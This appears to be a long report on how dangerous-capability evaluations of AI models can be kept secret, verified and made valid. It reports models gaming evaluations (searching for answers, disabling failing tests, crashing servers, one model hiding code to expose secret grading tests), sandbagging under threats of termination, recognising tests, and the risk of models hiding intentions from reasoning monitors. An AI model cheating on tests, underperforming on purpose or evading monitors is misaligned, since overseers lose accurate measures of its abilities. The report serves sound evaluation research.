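| Harmless proxy questions | Public questions on related but safe knowledge | A score that others can reproduce | Ability on the proxy, and dangerous ability only if the two go together |
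| Published hash | The finished test file | A short fingerprint of the file | A file shown later is the one that existed on that date |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted weights and questions, and code that both sides have approved | A score and a signed record of the run | This code produced this score from these files |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, the questions and the computation | A score and a proof that others can check | The same, without trust in a chip maker |

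Reed and colleagues argue that an evaluator can publish a sample question and keep many of the benefits of secrecy, but evaluators can choose their best question to publish.

A marker string works only if the developer searches the training data for it and deletes the files that contain it. The marker is also lost when someone retypes or paraphrases a question. A marker in the SWE-bench files would not have kept the release notes that GPT-5.2 apparently memorized out of the training data, because those were ordinary documents that existed before the benchmark.

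It is hard to decide how many questions to hold back in a second, private set, and ISED Canada notes that evaluators disagree about this. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED Canada thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially.

### Deposits and proxy questions

Experts at an institute that holds the secret questions can read them, correct the answer key and, if they have the right model, run the test themselves. Secrecy prevents outsiders from doing any of this, so they have to rely on what the institute reports, as with any third-party attestation. ISED Canada considers holding such questions a good role for the institutes in the international network.

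The evaluator must also be free to deposit the questions. Under the terms Epoch described, it would have needed OpenAI's written permission to give the commissioned FrontierMath problems to an institute. Funders and evaluators could avoid this by agreeing to the deposit in the original contract.

Proxy questions test knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge instead of testing it directly. For example, a question about growing a harmless virus may draw on many of the skills needed to grow a dangerous one. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results on a public set of proxy questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Such a set removes most of the hazard and lets other teams repeat the test, but it doesn't prevent contamination, because developers can train models on the public questions.

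A trusted group could validate a proxy by testing several models on both the proxy and the hazardous questions and checking whether the scores rise together. They probably will, since stronger models tend to do better on most tests. But if a developer removes knowledge of dangerous pathogens from a model, its score on the hazardous questions could fall while its proxy score stays high, and the proxy would then exaggerate the danger. Extra training on dangerous material could have the opposite effect, which is worse because the proxy would understate the danger. A group that relies on a proxy therefore has to repeat the comparison when training methods change.

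### Fixing a test in advance with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file changes the string completely. With a good function, nobody can work back from the string to the file or find a second file that gives the same string. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash of a secret test before running it. If the evaluator later shows the test to an institute, the institute can hash it again to check whether it has changed. The evaluator should add some random characters to the file before hashing it, or outsiders could confirm a guess at a short question by hashing the guess.

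Publishing a hash of the test questions in advance prevents an evaluator from quietly dropping questions after seeing the results. The evaluator could still publish hashes of five tests and later mention only the most convenient one, unless they have to say in advance which test will count. A hash also doesn't show whether the test's answers are correct.

Hashing each question separately allows better sampling. After the evaluator publishes the hashes, an outside party picks question numbers at random, and the evaluator must reveal those questions to a qualified reader. This prevents the evaluator from substituting questions or choosing flattering ones. If mathematicians had read ten random problems from the original FrontierMath set, where 42% had errors, the chance that all ten were sound would have been 0.58^10, or about 0.4%, so they would almost certainly have discovered a problem with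 the set, provided they could recognise the errors.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company that owns the computer shouldn't be able to read it. The chip contains secret numbers that the manufacturer put there, and it uses them to sign a record of the software inside the enclave. This is attestation by hardware. Trask and colleagues describe a test that works roughly as follows:

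1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software, and one of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine.
2. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with the ones they expect. For this they need software that anyone can rebuild from public code with an identical result.
4. The developer sends encrypted weights and the evaluator sends encrypted questions.
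5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen. Then it shuts down.

Either side may also want to hide some of its code. The enclave can allow this if the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that signs and publishes a record linking the test result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a member of the public later uses the model through another enclave, the software checks that the model's hash matches the one in the record. This would be a much more direct way to tell whether a public service is running the tested model than a statistical comparison of answers.

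The early pilots were small or slow. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's institute ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of biology data. The trial took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and computing the results took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on the computation and approving it.

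Schnabl and colleagues tested a small Llama model in an enclave without a GPU, the chip that normally runs such models. It produced fewer than two tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Most of this 48-fold difference in cost came from the missing GPU, and they think a finished version with one might cost only about five times as much as an ordinary GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% with a different context size. Anyone using such a test to rule out a capability would have to show that compression hadn't hidden it.

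In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said these methods had to become significantly more efficient before they could handle frontier models. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tested a proprietary model this way. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small enough to run on one GPU. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, supplied encrypted prompts about weapons, cyber attacks, self-harm and other hazards, taken from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

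This pilot protected real secrets on both sides, which the 2024 trial had not. But Trask and colleagues report no scores, and prompts that try to elicit harmful content test a model's safeguards better than its abilities. They cite an earlier NVIDIA post for an overhead of less than 5% and give no measurement of their own. They describe legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and have not yet tried the method on the GPU clusters that larger models need.

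The security also had gaps. Google could not replace all of its proprietary code in the time available, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services signed and checked the record of what the enclave was running. Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company also owned the model and was the party the prompts had to be hidden from. An evaluator worried about deliberate cheating would want another company's cloud and an independent checking service. Researchers have also broken into earlier enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from the timing of operations.

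Cryptographic proofs don't rely on a chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could show that a model with a published hash gave certain answers, without revealing its weights. Schnabl and colleagues say current methods are orders of magnitude slower than their own. Whoever computes the proof also usually needs both the weights and the questions, so the developer would see the test. Secure hardware therefore looks more practical for secret questions for now. NIST is working to develop it further with OpenMined, which wrote the software for both pilots with Anthropic and Google.

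### Someone still has to read the questions

Hashes, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that the stated test ran unchanged. If Epoch had used all three on the original FrontierMath set, it could have shown that every score came from the unchanged test, but 42% of the problems would still have had errors. For a dangerous-capability test, these methods also don't show whether the questions are relevant to the threat model.

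Somebody who knows the field has to read the questions to judge whether they are sound, which takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks, which comes to at least 828 reviews, and any experienced programmer can read a Python task. Questions about dangerous pathogens need virologists whom the evaluator trusts with the content, and there are far fewer of those. An institute with only a few such people would do more good by having them carefully read a random tenth of a secret test than by certifying that the whole test ran as described.

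## Scores that reproduce but misstate what the model can do

An evaluation with sound questions can still produce a wrong score. The harness may be weak, the budget too small or the grading rule too generous, and the model may refuse, cheat or hold back. Most of these faults are part of the set-up, so a second team that copies it gets the same wrong score.

### Weak harnesses and small budgets

On a long task, the record of a model's work can become too long for the model to take in at once. Some harnesses then use compaction, which condenses the record and keeps what the task still needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated computer networks with compaction than without.

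Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, may contain another example of a harness lowering a score. When Meta ran GPT-5.4 on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past machine-learning competitions, the model won a medal in 18.6% of its attempts at 30 competitions, whereas OpenAI had reported 23.3%. Meta attributes the gap to differences between the harnesses, but with only 30 competitions, a gap of less than five points could also be chance.

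A gap of that size wouldn't have changed Meta's conclusion about its own model. Muse Spark won medals in 15.8% of attempts, and Meta's alarm threshold was 60%. A bigger concern is that Muse Spark stopped work after an average of just under 4 hours, although it had 24. Meta took this as a sign that the model can't yet do long, open-ended engineering work by itself. But a determined user could write a harness that sends the model back to improve its entry until the time runs out. Unless someone tries that, it's unclear how far the 15.8% reflects a lack of skill rather than stopping early.

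Token budgets have a similar effect. In the UK AISI test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If that is a relative increase, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack on the smaller budget could complete about 16 on the larger one. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, UK AISI allowed the model 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow cyber tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and performance kept improving up to both limits.

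If the model's successes were legitimate, a score measured with a budget of 10 million tokens should be a lower bound on its ability, because the model could have achieved the same results with 100 million tokens and might have achieved more. A re-run at 10 million tokens would confirm the score at that budget, but it would still miss anything the model could do only with more tokens.

Before claiming that a model can't carry out an attack, evaluators should therefore test it with a budget based on the threat model. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a 100-million-token attempt costs $500. Failure at that budget is fairly reassuring if the assumed attacker is a teenager working alone, but not if it is a state intelligence service.

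Measuring how the token budget affects the score takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't require separate runs at each budget. An evaluator who logs the token count at each success can use one set of 100-million-token runs to work out the score at 10 or 30 million as well, provided the model didn't pace itself to the limit. Most of the compute goes to failed attempts, each of which may use ten times as many tokens as it would under a 10-million-token limit.

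Trying several harnesses takes staff time as well as tokens, and OpenAI considers it impractical at present to build the best possible harness for every task and model. Tuning can also inflate the score, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score goes up may be fitting them to those particular questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final score. An evaluator with 100 questions might then have 25 left, and a score of 50% on 25 questions has a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 5 points on all 100.

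Readers often can't tell how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's capabilities. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared eight developers' disclosures with the EU Code's elicitation requirements. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as extra attempts, tools and helpful-only models. Google DeepMind gave its model 10 to 50 attempts on cyber tasks. OpenAI said it had used custom training and prompting "where relevant", but didn't say in which tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods in the disclosures of Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers. These developers may have used some without reporting them. Meta's later report on Muse Spark does discuss its harnesses.

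### Refusals

A model that declines to answer a question usually gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. If it refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share p of the others right, then

observed score = (1 − r)p

A model that refuses 40% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right scores 42%. Without the refusals, it could have scored anywhere from 42% to 82%. Leaving out the refused questions and reporting 70% assumes that they are like the others. They probably aren't, because safeguards are most likely to block the most dangerous questions, which matter most to the claim.

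Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its comparison of chemical and biological capabilities because the model refused so often, which is much better than reporting a misleadingly low score. Meta was less careful with a set of Google DeepMind tests in which a model has to pursue a hidden goal without a monitor noticing. Meta explains that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 scored low because they often refused to pursue the hidden goal at all. But it still includes those scores in a table of capabilities, where a reader could easily conclude that the models are unable to do the task.

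Testing a helpful-only model removes most of the problem, but only the developer can supply one. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and what it calls a "railfree" version. Outsiders without such access can at least report how many answers were refusals, as OpenAI recommends. A search for stock phrases finds the obvious refusals, but someone has to read the answers to find subtler ones, such as a reply that stays vague about the crucial step.

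### Cheating, and what counts as success

Errors that raise scores come largely from reward hacking, which CAISI calls evaluation cheating. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how CAISI had used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for such cheating. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string of text, some models searched the internet for the string or for a walkthrough. On SWE-bench Verified, some looked up later versions of the software that already contained the fix, and others disabled the checks that their own code was failing. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, models were supposed to break into a server through a particular known vulnerability, but some flooded the server with traffic until it crashed, and the grader counted that as a success.

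Crashing the server produced a false success in 4.8% of all CVE-Bench attempts, and each of the other kinds of cheating did so in 0.1 to 0.3%. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. They are also percentages of all attempts, including failed ones, so cheating makes up a larger share of the successes. If a model succeeded on 20% of its attempts, and 4.8% of its attempts were false successes from crashing the server, those crashes would account for nearly a quarter of its score.

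A model may cheat without breaking any stated rule. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* explains that validity depends on what the evaluator intended to measure, not on what the model understood. It also describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

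A model's record on one test for cheating may not carry over to another. Meta ran ImpossibleBench, a public benchmark for reward hacking, and recorded no cheating by GPT-5.4, but METR had found enough reward hacking by the same model to halve its time horizon.

Cheating had a far larger effect on METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use for grading. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

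| How METR counted a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well as it did on similar tasks when it didn't cheat |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given | The shortcut demonstrates the ability in question |

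The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. The ranking therefore depends on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in 30, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 40. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%, so the model's 50% horizon is probably shorter than 20 hours. Counting it as success gives 70%, so the horizon is probably longer. Excluding those attempts gives 30 out of 60, or 50%, and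 a horizon of about 20 hours.

Anyone with the transcripts and the three rules could reproduce all three results, but that wouldn't show which one to believe. To decide, we would need to know how the model would have done on those 40 attempts if it had tried to solve the tasks honestly. New runs won't show this if the model cheats again. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so two teams could report different horizons for the same model because one stated the tasks' rules more firmly.

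How to score cheating depends on what the score is meant to show. A model that crashes a server hasn't shown that it can exploit a particular vulnerability, but it has shown that it can crash servers, which may be all an attacker needs to take a hospital's systems offline. A model that steals the answer to a research problem hasn't shown that it can do research, because a new problem has no answer to steal. METR wants to measure skill at software tasks, so counting cheating as success makes little sense. Counting it as failure is more defensible, but probably understates the skill of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved without cheating.

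METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI had shared other benchmark scores and the long-term trend made a sudden leap unlikely. That seems reasonable, but the conclusion is no longer based on METR's own test, and part of the evidence came from the model's developer. METR discloses that OpenAI reviewed its report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. It says the review didn't change its conclusions.

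### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can catch cheating only if they look at what the model did as well as its score. Spot checks of a few transcripts often miss it. If cheating occurs in 0.3% of attempts, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has a 74% chance of seeing no cheating. Reading every transcript takes too long when each one records hours of an agent's work.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having AI models review transcripts first. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search. People then checked the flagged transcripts and refined the reviewers' instructions. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI also runs several reviewer models and combines their scores, because a single model sometimes makes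 mistakes.

This reduces the human work without eliminating it. If 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, an AI reviewer that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts will flag 27 real cases and about 499 false ones. People then have to read 526 transcripts instead of 10,000, but only about one in 19 contains cheating, and the reviewer misses three cases. Someone also has to label a sample by hand to estimate the reviewer's error rates. If evaluators distribute the intended solutions to make reviewing easier, those solutions may end up in the training data of later models.

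Publishing transcripts lets outsiders do some of this work. When users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find future fixes in a project's version history, they could check the published transcripts to see which scores this had affected. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators ran the benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had run it with access. The benchmark's documentation had not made the preferred setting clear. Evaluators with secret questions can publish transcripts for only a subset of tasks, and doing so reveals those questions.

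### Closing the loopholes

Preventing cheating is better than removing it afterwards, because removal leaves gaps in the data like those in METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simplest way to prevent it is to block the model's internet access. Scale AI, which also evaluates models, found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks used in the tests.

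But real attackers and programmers have internet access. In CAISI's transcripts, models used the internet mostly to install software packages. On cyber tasks they also read documentation and looked up the factors of large numbers. Cutting off all access could make scores too low instead of too high. CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline but lets models in cyber tests install packages and visit approved sites.

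Rules in the prompt involve the same trade-off. CAISI used to forbid models in CVE-Bench from looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, which ruled out downloading the target's source code, as human researchers often do. The new rule allows the source code but still forbids detailed analyses of the vulnerability and ready-made attacks. CAISI also now tells the model that crashing the server in some other way will count as a failure. Evaluators have to enforce these rules, or models that break them will score higher than models that follow them.

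Evaluators can also test the tasks. A known solution should pass when run in the same environment as the model. If it doesn't, a file may be missing or the grader may be faulty. A program that does nothing should fail. A skilled person can then spend a day trying to pass without using the intended skill, for instance by editing the grader's files or searching the disk for the answer. If that works, the evaluator can remove the files containing the answer, restore the original tests before grading, or add tests that the model never sees.

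This work takes skilled labour and has to be repeated, because a stronger model may find a loophole that the previous one missed. Each repair also changes the test, so earlier scores can't be compared directly with new ones until somebody re-runs the older models, some of which may no longer be available.

### Models that hold back

Better tasks don't help much if the model underperforms on purpose. Meta first tested whether models can do this when told to, by instructing them to do badly on chemistry and biology questions and answer general-knowledge questions as usual. Muse Spark's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on chemistry and biology and by less than one point on general knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar results. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by less than three points.

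This shows that a model can fake a specific weakness, but not that it would do so unprompted. Meta therefore ran a second experiment that raised the stakes of the test without ever asking Muse Spark to underperform. At the lowest stakes, Meta told the model that the test would inform decisions about its deployment. At the highest, Meta said it had terminated earlier versions for showing too much expertise and would do the same to any model that exceeded safe limits. Accuracy on chemistry and biology fell by 2 to 4 points, with significant drops on two of six question sets, while accuracy on general knowledge held steady. The share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned hiding or limiting its abilities rose from 2.2% to 15.2%.

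Meta calls this emerging evidence of self-directed sandbagging but concludes that its real tests of dangerous capabilities were probably sound. The two statements are compatible, since those tests contain no threats to shut the model down. Meta's argument that Muse Spark's scores fit the trend set by other models is weaker support, because the models it compared often differ by more than four points on the same test, so a four-point drop wouldn't stand out.

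Apollo Research runs similar tests on OpenAI's models. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 would sandbag to avoid having capabilities removed. Apollo found no behavioural sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.5, even though it gave the model reason to believe that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% on one task where it had an incentive to score below 50%, and it got everything right on two other sandbagging tests.

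But in 52% of the samples from the task with the 50% incentive, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. Some samples named it as a test for sandbagging or deception. Without the incentive to fail, the figure was 0%, so the model apparently recognised the test from the story meant to tempt it.

GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it recognised that it was being tested. It got only 0.4% of the answers wrong. Even if all of those errors fell in the 48% of samples without clear signs of test awareness, its accuracy there was still above 99%, so the samples that mention a test don't account for the good result. The model may still have recognised the test in the other samples without saying so. More runs of the same task would give a more precise estimate of the 52% of samples with clear signs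 of awareness, but wouldn't settle whether it did.

Meta's results suggest that a model can often recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of suspicion in its reasoning is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. On Meta's chemistry and biology tests, at most 2.1% of Muse Spark's reasoning records in any question set contained a hint of suspicion. But when Meta asked directly whether tasks of this kind came from an evaluation, Muse Spark correctly identified 33% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 91%. These figures may overstate how well the models recognise tests, because a model that called every request a test would score 100%.

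Meta also compared samples that mentioned a test with samples that didn't, to see whether awareness changes behaviour. On a benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, Muse Spark correctly declined 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% when it didn't. Meta found significant differences on three alignment tests, out of 20 according to its summary and out of 10 according to its detailed analysis. In some of the other tests, the model voiced suspicion in only three samples, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The comparison also can't show that awareness caused the differences, since an obviously artificial question may both arouse suspicion and be easier to get right.

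Private and more realistic tests may help. Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 17.6% of samples on public alignment benchmarks and 1.0% of samples on Meta's unpublished ones. Meta suggests that the model had read about the public tests during training, or that Meta's scenarios were more believable. But realistic scenarios take longer to write, and outsiders can't examine private tests.

Reading the model's reasoning is the other main check. In Meta's experiments, a model was told to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and not to reveal it. An AI monitor that saw the model's reasoning caught 91 to 94% of the sandbagging, with false alarms in under 5% of cases. Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

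The method also restricts how developers can train their models. If a company trains a model to stop expressing bad intentions in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide them, and evaluators would then lose their best source of evidence. METR therefore praises OpenAI for not training against the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also somewhat reassured by the model's blatant cheating, because if OpenAI and METR could detect that, they would probably also have noticed something worse. A later model that misbehaves much less could be harder to judge, since it may have improved or may only have learned to evade detection. METR says evaluators can't tell which from a conventional pre-release test and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

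## How to argue that a test measures a real-world capability

Even if evaluators have dealt with weak harnesses, refusals, cheating and sandbagging, and a model's score is correct, they know only how the model did on some questions. To claim that it could or couldn't help someone build a weapon, they need several more steps, each resting on a premise that may be false.

### The chain from answers to risk

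Psychologists have studied such arguments since the 1950s, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity for measuring such traits. Samuel Messick later argued that validity depends not only on the test but also on how people interpret and use its scores, including the consequences. In 2013 Michael Kane turned this into a method in which researchers write down every inference between the score and the conclusion, then look for evidence for and against each one.

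*AgentStripes* (2026), a proposed rating scale for AI agents, uses Kane's four inferences. In a dangerous-capability evaluation they work like this:

- Scoring takes evaluators from the model's answers to a score. It assumes that the score reflects how good the answers were.
- Generalisation takes them from the score to a class of tasks. It assumes that the model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
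- Extrapolation takes them from that class of tasks to the real activity, for example from questions about laboratory work to laboratory work.
- Decision takes them from the real activity to a judgement of risk, such as whether to release the model.

Re-running a test and writing new questions provide evidence mainly about scoring and generalisation, and *AgentStripes* acknowledges that it has evidence for only parts of these two.

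*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses the argument as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M and assumptions A together imply the inference I. For generalisation, statistical theory supplies the assumptions of no contamination, random sampling and enough questions. No comparable theory covers extrapolation, so evaluators have to state their own assumptions and find evidence for them. If the evidence is weak, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that evaluators narrow the claim and try again.

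A narrower claim is often still useful. *Measurement to Meaning* gives the example of a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra problems, but poor evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability. Evaluators need more evidence the further their claim goes beyond what they measured.

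Evaluators have to check each inference separately, because one can hold while another fails. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, applied Kane's four checks to a capability scale based on benchmark scores. The scale passed the extrapolation check, partly because newer models tended to score higher on it (a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models). This seems lenient, since almost anything AI companies work on improves over time.

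The scoring inference failed because of differential functioning, which means that some tests were harder for certain models than for others of the same overall ability. Removing six suspect tests from the ten that anchored the scale hardly changed the models' ranking, but it halved the estimated effect of capability on price. The scale was therefore good enough for ranking models but not for measuring the distance between them. A safety threshold is a point on a scale, so a test that only ranks models correctly may still put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

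### Four kinds of evidence

Coverage is the easiest kind of evidence to collect. Evaluators list the steps in the threat model and check which ones the test includes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three technical barriers that currently make it very unlikely that a lone attacker could cause an epidemic: finding a suitable virus, making it in a laboratory, and planning and carrying out an attack without getting caught. A troubleshooting quiz covers only part of the laboratory barrier.

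A test can also cover the right step but pose a problem that a real attacker wouldn't need to solve. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that ProtocolQA tests whether models can find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Agreement with other measures of the same ability, which psychologists call convergent validity, is harder to get. The creator of BioLP-bench, another test of biological protocols, compared it with ProtocolQA in a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA (53% and 48%), but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude scored 7.1%. The creator concluded that the tests might not measure what people think they do, and said nobody knew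 why the results differed.

The post's author was less worried, because human experts and OpenAI's o1-preview had both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench. BioLP-bench could be harder, but that doesn't explain why it separated Claude and GPT-4o so much more clearly. With only two models, the gap could also come from chance or from a question format that suited one of them.

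Evaluators also need evidence that a test measures something other than general ability, known as discriminant validity. Suppose that, across many models, scores on a troubleshooting quiz have a correlation of 0.85 with success at real troubleshooting. That looks impressive. But if both also have a correlation of 0.9 with a general science benchmark, the correlation between quiz and troubleshooting among models of equal general ability is

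(0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21

The quiz then adds little to what the science benchmark showed. It could badly mislead evaluators about a model whose biological knowledge is unusually strong or weak for its general ability, such as one whose developer has removed its hazardous knowledge.

The most persuasive evidence is a score that predicts an outcome outside the test. In biology, that outcome could be how often novices complete a laboratory procedure with the model's help, and in cyber attack, how often the model breaks into real systems. Evaluators shouldn't assume that a score predicts such outcomes, as two results from OpenAI show. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that access to GPT-4o raised novices' scores on long biology questions from 20–30% to 50–70%. A month later, it reported that GPT-4o alone had scored about 0% on what seemed to be the same test. OpenAI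 may have changed the questions or the marking in between, but if it didn't, the model's own score was a poor guide to how much it helped people.

### How often benchmark writers check validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how benchmark writers handle these questions. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out those that clearly didn't present a suitable benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

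The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors claimed. The table gives the main results.

| What the articles did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Used random sampling for at least some of the tasks | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
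| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the articles that defined the ability, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers contest. The 53.4% figure for validity evidence is lenient because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

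Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore approximate, but even a sizeable error wouldn't change the conclusion that few benchmark writers sample tasks randomly or measure uncertainty.

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks in general, few of which concerned weapons or cyber attacks. Their findings still matter for dangerous-capability evaluations because developers often borrow general benchmarks. For example, FutureHouse wrote ProtocolQA to test whether AI could assist biologists, and OpenAI later used it to assess the risk from biological weapons. A borrowed test can have hidden peculiarities. Bean and colleagues mention a mathematics exam that bans calculators, where the examiners choose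 numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

### A rule-out argument, inference by inference

The table gives the premise behind each inference in the argument "the model scores below experts on a troubleshooting quiz, so it cannot help a novice build a weapon".

| Inference | Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
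| Scoring | The model did its best, and the grader marked its answers correctly | A much higher score with better tools, or errors in the answer key |
| Generalisation | The model would also score below experts on other troubleshooting questions | New questions, or questions about one particular pathogen, on which it matches experts |
| Extrapolation | A novice needs expert-level advice, and the quiz captures all the help the model can give | Novices who complete a harmless practice procedure more often with the model than without it |
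| Decision | Troubleshooting is the barrier that stops novices, and they have no way round it | A workable plan that avoids the difficult laboratory steps, or gets someone else to do them |

In September 2024, OpenAI argued that o1-preview couldn't give novices meaningfully better help, because making a weapon requires hands-on laboratory skills that models can't replace. OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* examines whether each test is clearly easier than helping a novice and whether the model clearly fails it. A test can support OpenAI's claim only if it meets both conditions.

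None of the three did. ProtocolQA was probably easier than helping a novice, but the final version of o1-preview scored 81% on it, compared with about 79% for experts using Google. On Cloning Scenarios, which is about joining pieces of DNA, a near-final version scored 39.4% and experts scored 60%. But this test may be harder than the real work, since experts need special software and 10 to 60 minutes per question, and some weapons don't involve cloning. If it is harder, failing it doesn't show that a model would fail at the real work.

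The remaining test asked about knowledge that specialists rarely write down. A near-final o1-preview scored 69.1%, but OpenAI published no expert score for comparison. By one count, only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, were free of errors. If the specialist test had similar problems, a score of 69% could already match an expert's. Having experts take the same test would largely solve this, because errors in the answer key would lower their scores too.

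Generalisation was better supported for Cloning Scenarios. With 41 questions, a score of 39.4% has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, so the model was 2.7 standard errors below the experts' reported score. Chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. But a model that scores 40% on one virus and 90% on another may look harmless on average while giving excellent advice about the second.

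The weakest premise is that a novice needs expert-level advice. A novice who has only a search engine could benefit greatly from a model that knows less than an expert but much more than the novice. Novices can also ask follow-up questions, break a problem into parts and try again. The relevant standard is therefore the least help that would make a difference, and comparing the model with experts doesn't establish what that is.

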